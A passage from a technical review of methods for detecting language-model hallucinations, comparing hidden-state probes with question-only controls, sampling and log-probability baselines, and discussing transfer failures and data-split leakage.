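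The estimate can also be too high. sBERT may miss features of the question that aren't specific to Llama, such as how obscure a person is. If the probe picks up obscurity and the control doesn't, subtracting their scores leaves the effect of obscurity in the estimate of self-awareness. So the AQE is a good warning sign, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure a model's self-awareness.

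Comparing answers within a topic avoids the subtraction. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is better still, as in Servedio and colleagues' test on TriviaQA. A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer starts can't do better than chance on this test, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

### Probes that never see an answer

That restriction applies to the probes in *No Answer Needed* by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), who ask whether a model's activations at the end of a question predict whether it will answer correctly. Their probe is the direction from the average hidden state before wrong answers to the average before right ones. They trained it on TriviaQA for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other sets of open-ended questions.

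They also trained a question-only control on TriviaQA, using logistic regression on question encodings from an OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC range across the six models.

| Test questions | Question-only control | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759–0.852 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583–0.723 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Countries of cities | 0.663–0.710 | 0.732–0.880 |
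| Simple arithmetic | 0.337–0.528 | 0.782–0.858 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.568–0.638 | 0.586–0.770 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.558–0.598 | 0.499–0.601 |

On TriviaQA, the control beat the probe for five of the six models, so results from that dataset alone would give no reason to examine the model's activations. On birth years, cities and arithmetic, the probe beat the control for every model, which is much better evidence that the activations contain information the control doesn't use.

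The comparison doesn't establish Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' further claim that this signal isn't present in the question's meaning alone. The control was trained on trivia, so it couldn't learn what makes a birth-year question hard. A control trained on birth-year questions would show how much of the signal is in the questions themselves. The probe and the control also use different classifiers, and a simple difference of averages may transfer better than logistic regression regardless of the input.

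The probe may well be detecting fame. For Mistral-7B, the correct birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein score highest, and those of the actors Jim Carter and David Keith score lowest. Darwin's birth year is easier than either actor's for any model. A probe that ranks people by fame would transfer from trivia to birth years, but we would learn little from it about Mistral in particular. However, fame can't explain why the probe works on "What is 5 plus 2?"

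The directions the researchers found on their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and notable people. The researchers conclude that some directions capture cues from one dataset instead of correctness. They may be right, but two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so we can't tell from the angle what either direction means.

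### Why predicting difficulty is still useful

In practice, it may not matter whether a detector recognizes hard questions or false answers. If a company's chatbot gets 80% of history questions wrong, the company should send history questions to a search tool or a person. In the two-topic example, that policy catches 80% of the errors, and 80% of its flags are correct. A probe that runs before the model answers also lets the system skip generating a bad answer, which is one of the uses Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have in mind.

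A detector that relies on cues in the question can be useful, but a question-only classifier offers the same benefit without access to the model's activations. A probe has to beat that classifier to justify using activations. A rule based on topic also fails if the mix of topics changes or a new version of the model learns more history. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on topic would always flag its correct answers about Lincoln. If the cue comes from an incomplete answer list, predicting it has no practical use, because the flagged answers may be true.

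### RAGTruth, where the task predicts the label

Tasks can act as cues, just as topics can. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B of 86% for business descriptions, 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

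Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On the test set it got an AUROC of 0.712. The two-score formula reproduces this figure. The published precision values imply hallucination rates of 82%, 34.7% and 34% in the test set, so with equal numbers of answers per task,

$$h = \frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.347 + 0.34} \approx 0.544, \qquad c = \frac{0.653 + 0.66}{0.18 + 0.653 + 0.66} \approx 0.879,$$

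and their average is 0.712. ReDeEP, then a leading detector on this dataset, got 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in the other. ReDeEP compares how much a model draws on the supplied text with how much it draws on what it learned in training.

The next table lists the tasks separately. The feature classifier uses the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

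| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag business descriptions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Feature classifier | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

ReDeEP scores below chance on business descriptions and at most 0.636 on any single task, but 0.732 on all three combined. This is possible because only about 27% of the pairs in the combined test compare two answers from the same task, so most of the score depends on telling tasks apart, which is easy. A linear probe on Llama's last layer recognized the JSON task perfectly.

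After the correction, the linear probe still scores modestly above chance within tasks (0.64 to 0.69) and beats ReDeEP on all three. Its results with Llama-3-8B are less consistent, at 0.875 on questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that RAGTruth itself isn't at fault, because its creators reported results by task; later papers combined them.

### Near-random scores on other data

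More worryingly, Dubanowska and colleagues found that classifiers trained on RAGTruth transferred poorly to SQuAD, where the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama-2-7B, the linear probe scored 0.514 on SQuAD, compared with 0.686 when trained on SQuAD itself. The feature classifier scored 0.485, compared with 0.668. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was no better. They conclude that no method they considered beats chance outside its training data.

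The reported AUROCs may exaggerate the failure, because many of them seem to be computed from yes/no decisions instead of the detector's full range of scores. The reported AUROC often equals the reported recall, as it would if AUROC were computed from decisions and recall were averaged over the two labels. In several transfer tests, the feature classifier flagged every answer and got an AUROC of exactly 0.500. By the two-score formula, a detector that flags everything gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ even if its scores rank the answers perfectly. A threshold that no longer fits the new data, like Azaria and Mitchell's on generated sentences, would therefore look the same as a total loss of signal.

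SAPLMA doesn't appear to have this problem, since it scored 0.552 on SQuAD while flagging every hallucination. That score is still poor, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

ReDeEP got 0.516 on SQuAD after tuning on RAGTruth, and the paper reports the same 0.516 in its results for SQuAD alone. ReDeEP doesn't work on SQuAD, so this result is not evidence about transfer. Dolly, another set of questions with supporting text, provides clearer evidence. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP got 0.622 on Dolly after tuning on Dolly and 0.501 after tuning on RAGTruth.

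### Training on many datasets

If a probe fails on other datasets because it learned the cues of one dataset, training it on many datasets should help, since few cues will work in all of them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, using supplied answers and measuring accuracy, where chance is 50%.

A logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA items but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. Simply asking the model whether each answer was correct did better on those eight, at 63.3%. This fits with what Namjoo and colleagues found about the wording of TruthfulQA's answers, since a preference for denials would not help in judging a news summary.

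Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which belong to three other kinds (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). Accuracy rose to 69.2% with logistic regression and 70.5% with a difference of averages. Logistic regression reached 79.1% when it also trained on the test datasets' own training items, so the broad training closed about 60% of the gap. Variety mattered far more than amount, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

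A shared cue, GPT-4's writing style, does not seem to explain the recovery. The researchers mostly had GPT-4-turbo write false answers for datasets that had none, so a probe might have learned to recognize its general style. But the difference-of-averages probe was 71.5% accurate on the four test datasets that come with their own wrong options, compared with 69.4% on the four that apparently needed GPT-4's false answers.

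It is harder to rule out that the probe detects plausibility rather than truth. In the sentence-completion tasks, the "true" answer is the more sensible ending to a story, so a probe that detects odd text would do well. The same probe also worked on factual questions, but this could mean either that it detects truth or that the model represents supplied false answers of all kinds as slightly odd text. Liu and colleagues say their result supports an optimistic hypothesis, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence allows. The probe was also tested only on text supplied to the model, not on text it generated.

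### What the training examples fail to separate

A large training set doesn't help a probe distinguish two properties that always occur together in it. Many lie-detection probes failed a role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues, who traced the failures to the composition of the training data. The probes in the comparison are all linear and differ mainly in their training examples.

In one test, the model is asked "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is given in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the false answer in the right ones, "[11]". On Llama-3.3-70B, nearly every earlier probe ranked the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception was a probe that gives inverted results on other tests. The probe with by far the largest training set, nearly 130,000 responses, scored 0.03. In ordinary training data, truthful answers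 usually also follow instructions, so probes don't learn to distinguish truthfulness from obedience.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored a perfect 1.0 on this test, which they say is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove this confusion. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers, when true and false ones shared the same persona prompt, is more impressive. But they expect that other confusions remain. One earlier probe passed all their confounder tests on a Gemma model and still scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers.

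### What a failed transfer can't prove

When a probe fails to transfer to another dataset, it has often learned only a cue. But changing the dataset usually changes several other things that could also explain the failure.

The kind of error may differ between datasets. An unsupported claim in a business description and a forgotten birth year both count as hallucinations under some definitions, but a model could represent them quite differently. A probe trained on one might detect something real and still miss the other. The drop that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on math word problems may be an example. They describe it as a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness, but their probe did well on simple arithmetic. Unlike simple arithmetic, the word problems take several steps, and the model hasn't taken any of them when the question ends, so whether it will make a mistake in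 a later step may not be settled yet.

The format may differ too. RAGTruth's answers are often whole paragraphs, while SQuAD's questions call for a short phrase, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers lose accuracy on long ones. The label source also changes. Human annotators labeled RAGTruth, but for SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare each answer with a reference. If the two label sources disagree about true additions, a detector that predicts one kind of label perfectly will still score lower on the other. The cross-dataset results in *PARALLAX* also mix such changes.

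RAGTruth allows a cleaner test of transfer between tasks, because its tasks share annotators and a labeling criterion. Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes on one task at a time, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on and 0.45 to 0.56 on the others. SAPLMA did better on business descriptions after training on summaries (0.653) than after training on business descriptions (0.533). When detectors score this low even on the task they were trained on, the main problem is that they are weak, and a transfer test can reveal little more.

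Successful transfer also needs careful interpretation, because two datasets can share the same cues. A probe that flags obscure names will work on any dataset of people, and one that treats yes/no answers as correct will work wherever such questions are easy to guess. Running the question-only control on both datasets helps show whether cues in the question explain the result. If the control's score drops about as much as the probe's on the new dataset, those cues probably explain the loss. If the control scored near 0.5 on the original dataset and the probe still fails on the new one, the loss must have another cause. The best way to find it is to change one thing at a time, for example by having a second judge label the same answers, or by keeping the definition of the labels and asking for a paragraph instead of a phrase.

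## Baselines: log-probabilities, self-evaluation and sampling consistency

A probe that passes all these checks may still not be worth training, because other methods work from the model's output alone and most need no labels. Papers disagree on whether probes do better or worse than these baselines, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Scores from a single answer

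Suppose a model answers question $q$ with an answer $a$ made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The logarithm of the answer's probability is then a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A detector flags answers for which this sum is low. Every extra token lowers it, so many researchers divide by $n$ to get the length-normalized log-probability. Perplexity expresses the same average in another form:

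$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\log p(a \mid q)\Big).$$

Perplexity rises exactly when the average log-probability falls, so the two rank answers identically and have the same AUROC. A paper that lists both is listing the same baseline twice. These scores require no extra computation if the model's operator exposes the probabilities.

P(True) makes the model check its own answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A model first proposes an answer. It then receives the question and the answer with a prompt asking whether the answer is true, and the hallucination score is

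$$1 - p(\text{“True”} \mid q, a).$$

P(True) takes one more short pass through the model. It worked better when the prompt also included many of the model's own sampled answers, but it then needs as much compute as a sampling method. Papers call both versions P(True), and some researchers also add solved examples to the prompt, so their version uses labels.

### Scores from several answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that samples $N$ further answers and checks each sentence $r$ of the original answer against them. With an entailment model as the checker, the score is the average probability of a contradiction:

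$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r, s_j).$$

Another version prompts a language model to do the checking. It was clearly the most accurate on the 238 GPT-3 passages in the original study, but it required a lot of computation.

Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question $K$ times.
2. An entailment model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
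3. The researcher computes the entropy over the groups $c$:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c).$$

To estimate the probability $p(c)$, one can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples, which also works for closed models that expose no probabilities.

EigenScore also samples answers, but it compares their hidden states instead of their meanings. Chen and colleagues point out that, up to a constant factor, it equals the log-determinant of the hidden states' covariance matrix, so it grows with the volume they span. Because EigenScore doesn't group answers by meaning, differently worded versions of one answer can raise it while leaving semantic entropy at zero.

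| Method | What it needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, perplexity | token probabilities | none |
| P(True) | probability of one word | one short pass, or samples as well |
| SelfCheckGPT | text | $N$ more answers, $N$ checks per sentence |
| Semantic entropy | text, sometimes probabilities | $K$ answers, up to $K(K-1)$ entailment checks |
| EigenScore | hidden states | $K$ answers |
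| Trained probe | hidden states, labels for training | almost none |

### One question, five answers

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" five times. The probabilities here are invented, and each word counts as one token. The model starts with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 20%, "The" 25% and "It's" 20%. After "The" or "It's", it names Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%.

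| Sampled answer | Tokens | Probability | Summed log-probability | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.300 | −1.20 | −1.20 | 3.33 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.120 | −2.12 | −1.06 | 2.89 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 6 | 0.135 | −2.00 | −0.33 | 1.40 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.200 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 5.00 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 6 | 0.090 | −2.41 | −0.40 | 1.49 |

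For the third row, the calculation is $0.25 \times 0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.135$, since "capital" follows "The" with probability 0.9 and the next three words each have probability 1.

Both single-answer scores misrank answers in this example. The summed log-probability makes "Sydney" look more reliable than "The capital of Australia is Canberra", because the correct sentence is longer. Perplexity overcorrects for length and ranks the false sentence (1.49) as far more reliable than the correct one-word answer (3.33), because the sentence contains several easily predicted words.

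Likelihood is also misleading when one answer has many phrasings. The three versions of "Canberra" have a combined probability of 0.555, but no single version has more than 0.30. A model could put all its probability on one answer and still give each wording a low probability.

Semantic entropy removes this problem by grouping the answers. Three of the five mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, so the version based on shares gives

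$$H = -0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 \approx 0.67 .$$

If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, the maximum for five samples. The probability-based version gives Canberra $0.555/0.845 = 0.657$ and Sydney 0.343, for an entropy of 0.64.

But if all five samples were "Sydney", the entropy would be zero, the same as for five samples of "Canberra". *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains this limitation by splitting the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning into two parts. The first comes from the spread of answers under one given model, and the second comes from not knowing whether that model is the right one. Semantic entropy equals the first part. The second is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

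Repeated errors put a limit on the AUROC. Let $r$ be the share of hallucinations with zero entropy and $z$ the share of correct answers with zero entropy. Even if every other hallucination outranks every correct answer,

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-r) + \frac{r z}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $z = 0.8$, the limit is 0.82. A probe can in principle exceed it, because hidden states may differ between a repeated error and a repeated correct answer.

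### Semantic entropy against a probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested this idea on four small models and three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended versions of medical exam questions). They took 1,000 questions from each set, using 70% for training and 15% for testing. For each question, the model gave one low-temperature answer, which a judge model marked, and ten high-temperature answers for calculating semantic entropy.

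The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The likelihood score is the average log-probability of the answer. The last column gives results for a second logistic regression that combines the probe's score with semantic entropy. The figures are AUROCs with standard deviations from resampling the test questions.

| Model and dataset | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe and entropy |
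|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.664 ± 0.045 | 0.884 ± 0.027 | 0.813 ± 0.035 | 0.863 ± 0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.632 ± 0.037 | 0.844 ± 0.032 | 0.888 ± 0.025 | 0.910 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.504 ± 0.029 | 0.752 ± 0.041 | 0.752 ± 0.045 | 0.785 ± 0.042 |
| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 ± 0.042 | 0.823 ± 0.036 | 0.750 ± 0.044 | 0.796 ± 0.038 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BioASQ | 0.656 ± 0.040 | 0.737 ± 0.042 | 0.669 ± 0.036 | 0.702 ± 0.035 |
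| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 0.663 ± 0.041 | 0.717 ± 0.039 | 0.709 ± 0.043 | 0.722 ± 0.041 |
| Gemma 3 4B, BioASQ | 0.647 ± 0.041 | 0.777 ± 0.039 | 0.746 ± 0.045 | 0.761 ± 0.043 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 0.681 ± 0.043 | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.759 ± 0.039 | 0.791 ± 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedicalQA | 0.690 ± 0.055 | 0.688 ± 0.056 | 0.642 ± 0.053 | 0.666 ± 0.052 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedicalQA | 0.613 ± 0.044 | 0.648 ± 0.052 | 0.671 ± 0.048 | 0.681 ± 0.048 |
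| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | 0.635 ± 0.033 | 0.701 ± 0.057 | 0.755 ± 0.059 | 0.789 ± 0.050 |
| Ministral 8B, MedicalQA | 0.551 ± 0.059 | 0.772 ± 0.042 | 0.569 ± 0.051 | 0.628 ± 0.049 |

Semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers, beats the probe in eight of the twelve rows, loses in three and ties in one. Likelihood, which needs no extra answers, beats the probe in only two. So the claim that probes often fail to beat simple baselines holds here for semantic entropy, but mostly not for likelihood.

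The error bars are wide enough to make most individual results uncertain. On MedicalQA with Llama, likelihood scores 0.048 higher than the probe, which is less than one standard deviation of either score. If the errors in the two scores were independent, semantic entropy and the probe would differ by more than two standard deviations only for Ministral on MedicalQA. Both methods score the same questions, so some of the error probably cancels. Resampling the difference directly would give a more precise comparison, but Phillips and colleagues don't report one.

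The probe is also at a disadvantage because it has no access to the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best at the answer, so a probe there might have narrowed the gap.

### What combining the two achieved

In the table reported by Phillips and colleagues, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in five rows and lowered it in seven, including a drop from 0.772 to 0.628 for Ministral on MedicalQA. For semantic entropy, this doesn't support their claim that adding the probe consistently improves AUROC over entropy-based methods. The claim fits better for scores that take little compute. Adding the probe to likelihood raised AUROC in ten of twelve cases, but the combination never beat the probe alone by more than 0.015, so likelihood contributed very little.

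A combination shouldn't do worse than one of its inputs, since it can always ignore the other. This one probably did because Phillips and colleagues fitted the probe and the combination on the same questions. A probe scores much better on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. They mention the overlap as a source of mild optimism, but it would make the combination worse on the test set. The table therefore probably understates what the probe can add.

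The best evidence for the probe comes from Qwen's results on TriviaQA. Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores than the right ones. Phillips and colleagues show this in a plot but don't report the AUROC among the zero-entropy answers, which would measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones when semantic entropy can't.

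They also tested how well each method lets an operator limit the error rate among displayed answers. They used separate questions to set a threshold meant to keep the share of wrong answers at or below a target, then measured how far the share on the test questions was from that target. Averaged over targets from 5% to 30% and over the four models, the probe missed by 6.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and semantic entropy by 8.4, although semantic entropy had the higher average AUROC. On BioASQ, the probe missed by 21.5 points and semantic entropy by 10.9. An operator therefore can't tell from AUROC alone which method will keep the error rate closer to a target.

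### A comparison where the probe usually wins

*OpenHalDet* reports results more favorable to probes. It compares 16 detectors on answers that four Llama and Qwen models wrote for 17 datasets, grouped into eight kinds of task. SAPLMA, its standard trained probe, beats perplexity in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task, and semantic entropy in 28 of the 30 that have scores for both methods. SAPLMA also beats the best of nine output-based methods, chosen with hindsight for each combination, in 21 combinations.

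According to the benchmark, access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better detection. For Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use probabilities average 0.665 and methods that use internals average 0.659. But the average for internals mixes trained probes with EigenScore and other methods that use no correctness labels, so we can't infer much about probes from it. Some differences between individual methods are large. On multilingual reading questions with the same model, perplexity scored 0.791 and SAPLMA 0.680.

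*OpenHalDet*'s baseline results also conflict with those of Phillips and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity averaged 0.760 on question answering and semantic entropy averaged 0.625. *OpenHalDet* used five samples instead of ten, and its question-answering average includes multiple-choice sets, where the answers are letters that give an entailment model little meaning to compare. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with example answers in the prompt and labels from a judge, perplexity slightly beat semantic entropy for Llama (0.784 to 0.773) but scored about 0.10 lower for Mistral. A paper that reports only one of these baselines may have used the weaker one for its model.

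*OpenHalDet* also trained SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset. The perplexity baseline involved no such training, so some of SAPLMA's lead may come from the labels instead of the activations.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Probes can also be trained on labels derived from sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed semantic entropy from ten samples per training question and split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. Training needs no correctness labels, and using the trained probe requires no repeated sampling.

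The study used models that are now old, such as Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, but it is still useful because it compared entropy probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness. On tasks seen in training, the two were about equal, with average differences from −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points depending on the model and answer length. On tasks left out of training, the entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Full semantic entropy still beat both, but it took roughly ten times as much compute as generating one answer.

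Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict from a model's hidden states than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model. A correctness probe may instead learn which topics a dataset makes hard. In one experiment, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the question's topic. On BioASQ, however, they suspect that the probe mostly recognized yes/no questions, which allow few answers and so tend to have low entropy.

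A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also learns to miss errors that the model makes consistently, because an error repeated in all ten samples gets the training label "low". In the newer tests by Phillips and colleagues, which used familiar tasks, the entropy probe averaged 0.745 on TriviaQA and the correctness probe averaged 0.801, so correctness labels seem to help when the test resembles the training data.

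### Long answers at a hundredth of the compute

Sampling takes much more compute for long answers, because the model has to write several biographies instead of several names. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini split each long answer into single claims. They fed each claim back to a language model and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the claim. They trained on claims covering many topics and tested on claims from 30 biographies.

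The probes reached AUROCs from 0.726 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.758 for Llama 3.1 405B. They beat semantic entropy and P(True), and roughly matched the best methods in the comparison, which build a graph linking claims to the sampled answers that contain them. On the 405B model, the probe needed about a hundredth of the computation of a graph method with ten samples, and a little less than a tenth of that of methods with five samples.

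Probes match a method that needs far more compute, which is a strong argument for them, but the comparison has gaps. To save money, Han and colleagues ran semantic entropy on only 20% of the test claims. Their version of SelfCheckGPT asked the model to judge each claim in the context of its own text, without drawing samples, so it doesn't test sampling consistency. They also left out log-probability, the one baseline that could require as little compute as probes. Obeso and colleagues partly fill that gap by showing that their linear probes beat perplexity and token entropy by a wide margin on long answers.

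The probe reads the model's hidden states as it processes a claim that GPT-4o-mini has rewritten, not the hidden states from when the original text was generated. This makes the method closer to a fact-checker than to a monitor of the model's own uncertainty. A probe on the 8B model scored 0.767 on the 405B model's claims and 0.741 on the 8B model's own. This is convenient for checking a closed model's output, but a probe that works better on another model's claims is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

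Han and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 claims by web search costs about $6.60, so labeling the 4,469 training claims for the 405B model would cost about $30. An operator pays this once, whereas sampling adds to the cost of every answer.

### A trained detector without activations

If training makes the difference, a detector trained on output probabilities should also improve. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) built such a detector in *HALT*. For every token, it takes the 20 highest log-probabilities and five numbers derived from them, such as their entropy. A small recurrent network processes these numbers token by token in both directions, then averages its states over the most active 15% of tokens. The network has about 5 million parameters and was trained on roughly 60,000 labeled responses, without access to the words or the hidden states.

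Shapiro and colleagues measure performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses. On a mixed test set of ten kinds of task, HALT scored 0.670 with Llama 3.1 8B, while perplexity scored 0.340. Logistic regression on summary statistics of the log-probabilities, trained on the same data, scored 0.430. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the order of the probabilities carries information that is lost in averaging.

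The macro-F1 scores exaggerate the difference between the methods. Random labels would score 0.507 on this test, higher than both simple methods. This suggests that the threshold was badly placed, since the same one was used for all ten kinds of task even though their hallucination rates varied widely. On RAGTruth, perplexity had a macro-F1 of 0.260 and HALT 0.657, but their AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were much closer, at 0.630 and 0.707.

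Two of the controls for HALT are more convincing. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. A text classifier trained on the same responses got a macro-F1 of 0.619, so HALT's 0.670 isn't just a result of having many labels. HALT's advantage over the text classifier was mostly larger on tasks that neither had trained on.

Most of these tests use supplied text, but Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on Llama's own answers. On SQuAD, HALT scored 0.90, compared with 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.45 for EigenScore. On CoQA (questions within a conversation), HALT scored 0.65, compared with 0.91 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.80 for EigenScore. The SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore results come from another paper, so the answers and labels may differ. HALT also transfers poorly between models. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it was trained on Llama's probabilities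 and tested on Qwen's.

HALT shows that a serious baseline can use the same kind of training as a probe. It doesn't show whether activations are better, because Shapiro and colleagues didn't train a hidden-state probe on the same 60,000 responses.

### Making the comparison fair

A trained probe is fitted to a dataset's labels, while a perplexity baseline applies the same rule to every dataset. If errors on some dataset tend to have low perplexity, giving the baseline an AUROC of 0.30, a logistic regression trained on perplexity alone would reverse the score and get 0.70.

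The remedy is to train a small model on output features, using the probe's training questions and labels:

$$p_{\text{out}}(a) = \sigma\big(w \cdot f(a) + b\big).$$

Here $f(a)$ could contain the average and lowest log-probability, the average entropy of the next-token distributions and the answer's length. Length should be included because it alone performs about as well as some published detectors. If the probe takes its hidden state from the exact answer tokens, the output features should come from those tokens too. If a probe beats this model, the labels alone can't explain its advantage.

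Sampling baselines need tuning as well. A researcher who chooses the probe's layer on validation data should also use that data to choose the number of samples and the temperature. The number of samples matters partly because semantic entropy, when calculated from the share of samples in each meaning group, depends only on the group sizes. Five samples allow seven different scores, and ten allow about forty. With few samples, many right and wrong answers tie, which usually lowers the AUROC. Sampling baselines also need a test in which the model generates its own answers, because they score at chance by design when the answers are supplied.

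Evaluations should report the compute and labels each method needs alongside its AUROC. *OpenHalDet* reports the time to prepare features, train and score, which is better than timing only the final step. On its question-answering tasks, fast methods often came close to those that sample extra answers, while sampling helped more on reasoning and code. A probe that trails semantic entropy by 0.03 may still be the sensible choice if it needs a tenth of the compute. If it beats perplexity by only 0.01, the gain may not justify collecting labels.

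### Whether the activations add anything

The AUROCs of two separate detectors don't show whether using both would help. Suppose that each detector's scores follow a normal distribution among correct answers and another with the same spread among hallucinations. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so that $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the baseline has distance $d_1$, the probe has $d_2$, and their scores have correlation $\rho$ within each class, then the best weighted sum has

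$$d^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - \rho\, d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

How much a probe adds to a baseline depends on how correlated their scores are. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.80 and the probe has 0.75, combining them gives 0.86 when their scores are uncorrelated and 0.81 when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the probe adds almost nothing. A probe can therefore be useful even if its AUROC is lower than the baseline's, and one with a slightly higher AUROC may mostly repeat the same information.

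A researcher can fit one logistic regression on the output features and another on those features plus the probe's score, then compare their AUROCs on held-out questions. The probe's scores for the training questions should come from cross-validation, in which each question is scored by a probe that didn't train on it. This avoids the problem that probably spoiled the combination with semantic entropy. The improvement needs its own error bar, computed by resampling the questions and recalculating both AUROCs each time.

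## Data splits, layer selection and the size of the test set

Suppose a model answers every question ten times, and a researcher randomly puts three quarters of the answers in the training set and the rest in the test set. The test answers are new, but most of the questions aren't. A question stays on one side only if all ten of its answers land there, so the share of questions on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.94 .$$

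This is leakage, because the probe gets information about the test items during training. It can learn which questions the model usually gets wrong, or memorize the wording of one answer and recognize a paraphrase of it. TruthfulQA's lists of near-identical answers make it easy to recognize paraphrases.

### Splitting by answer or by question

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured the effect by training two detectors, HARP and the paper's own LOTUS, on the same answers and labels with both kinds of split. HARP, whose released code splits by answer, trains a small network on part of each token's final hidden state. LOTUS compresses the hidden states of nine layers. Splitting by answer raised the AUROC in all sixteen comparisons, by 2.4 to 13.3 points.

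Different questions about the same person can leak too. In *ScientistQA*, the model reads clues and picks one of two people, and the same people appear in multiple questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared a random split with one that keeps all questions about a person together. The paper tested a neural-network probe modeled on Aiersilan's and its own detector, which removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference changes.

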